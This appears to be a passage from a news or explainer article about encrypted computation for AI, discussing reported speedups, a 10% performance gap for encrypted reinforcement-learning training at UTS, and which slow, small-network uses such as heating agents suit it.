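Diep Nguyen said the work "could be a cornerstone" for generative AI in the future, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. Encrypted computation is getting faster. Better planning of bootstrapping and related changes made the language model system almost nine times as fast, and Zhou's group achieved a speedup of up to 15 times by removing one step from the algorithm. But encrypted generative AI would need more than an optimiser, and UTS gives no evidence that its optimiser would work on a network the size of a generative model.

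UTS calls the findings early results, and for early results a 10% gap could be very good. An agent that learns partly from its own estimates has more ways to go wrong than a network that learns from labelled pictures, so staying close to ordinary training would be an achievement. The comparison with unencrypted training may also be too strict for some users. A hospital that can't legally share its records, or a factory that won't share its production data, can't use an outside agent that needs unencrypted data. Their alternatives are to train an agent themselves or go without, so an outside agent that performs 10% worse could still be worth having.

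Slow systems with small networks are the best candidates for encrypted training. A heating agent that decides once an hour could wait three minutes for an update without harm to the household. At one update an hour, 30,000 updates would take almost three and a half years with or without encryption, because the agent can't gather experience any faster. If a simulator supplied that experience in minutes, the encrypted updates would become the bottleneck.
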